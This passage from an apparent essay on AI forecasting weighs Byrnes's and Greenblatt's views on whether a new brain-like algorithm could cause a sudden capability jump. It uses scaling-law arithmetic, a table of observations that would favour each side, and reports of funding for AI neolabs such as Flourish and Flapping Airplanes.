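By February 2026, coding agents (language models that write and run software on their own) could do work that took a programmer hours. In an interview that month, Byrnes admitted some surprise at how capable these agents were, and withdrew an earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". Byrnes said the models might keep improving as chess programs do, without gaining every human ability, and warned against generalising from programming, where companies had paid for huge amounts of specialised training data.

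The forecast of a sudden new paradigm did not change, but Byrnes now stressed a narrower limit, that a language model can't keep learning for months and build each new idea on the last. It might invent a new mathematical concept, but the concept would stay in its temporary working text and not enter its weights. GPT-6 Astra's high score on research-level mathematics therefore counts against the broader claim, also made in the interview, that these models struggle with novel problems. It does not settle the narrower claim. A direct test would be to remove a field from a model's training data, then see whether copies could rebuild the field and keep extending it for a year. If they could, there would be less reason to expect a new paradigm at all.

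The interview also suggested that progress towards a new paradigm might be hard to see, because a researcher could solve part of the brain's algorithm without improving any language model, and most of the field might ignore it. The interviewer compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to rockets, and Byrnes added that inventing a heat tile for a rocket does nothing for aeroplanes.

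### Why a smooth scaling law cannot rule out a jump

A scaling law describes one way of building a model. In Kaplan's 2020 study, transformers and an older design called the LSTM each had a smooth curve, but the curves differed. Suppose a new algorithm gets $k$ times as much from each operation as the old one. It would shift the loss curve without changing its floor or exponent. Both curves would be smooth, and a forecaster who had seen part of either one could predict the rest. But a developer who switched algorithms and kept the compute the same would immediately get the improvement that the old algorithm would have needed $k$ times the compute to reach. The forecaster couldn't work out $k$ from the old curve. It could also be below one. In the scaling study of spiking language models, it was about 1/17 relative to the transformer at the largest budget.

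If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by $g$ each year, a $k$-fold jump equals $\ln k / \ln g$ years of progress. Greenblatt treats a 400-fold gain as roughly two years of progress, which makes $g$ about 20. A 10,000-fold gain would then equal about three years, and a millionfold gain less than five. Both are far below the 100 years that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity, because AI already improves so fast. The rarity of large discontinuities in the past is therefore only a limited reason to dismiss Byrnes's scenario.

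Outsiders might not see a jump if the new algorithm's developers started with very small runs and published the results. They would see the new algorithm start out less capable than the old one and overtake it as the runs grew. The developers could also fit a scaling law to their small runs and forecast the next one. If they kept those runs private, the algorithm could be fairly predictable to them and a complete surprise to everyone else.

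### Observations that would favour one side

| Disagreement | Would favour Byrnes | Would favour Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| How compact the algorithm is | One short program learns vision, language and movement without being redesigned for each | Progress comes from many separate improvements, each worth a little |
| How much hardware it needs | The first version to beat language models at something important trains on a few dozen chips | The first such version needs thousands of chips, and later ones need fewer |
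| How many groups see early versions | One group gets far ahead before its rivals know what it is doing | Several groups publish or sell partial versions |
| How strong early versions look | Toy demonstrations lead to expert-level work within months | Early versions do a few jobs well for a year or more before they spread to others |

Recent funding reports give some evidence of how many groups are looking. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that Flourish, a start-up that studies real neurons to build more efficient AI, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, the company wants to discover the fundamental algorithm of thought and use it to solve continual learning, the ability that Byrnes says language models lack. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now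 worth $6B*, describes a wider group of "neolabs" that do research before they build products. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute, though it had nothing for sale.

This funding makes it less likely that a new approach would go unnoticed until it outperformed language models, because investors are already watching and rival companies give outsiders more chances to see a partial success. But a private company can keep its results secret, and the researchers who worry Byrnes most are academics with toy models, who publish openly but get little attention.

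If Greenblatt is right, outsiders should see brain-like systems become useful but expensive, then gradually cheaper, over several years. If Byrnes is right, the research will look like a minor specialty until shortly before superintelligence, so the clearest evidence would come too late to serve as a warning. Both expect no impressive brain-like systems until the algorithm is discovered, so the lack of them today favours neither side.
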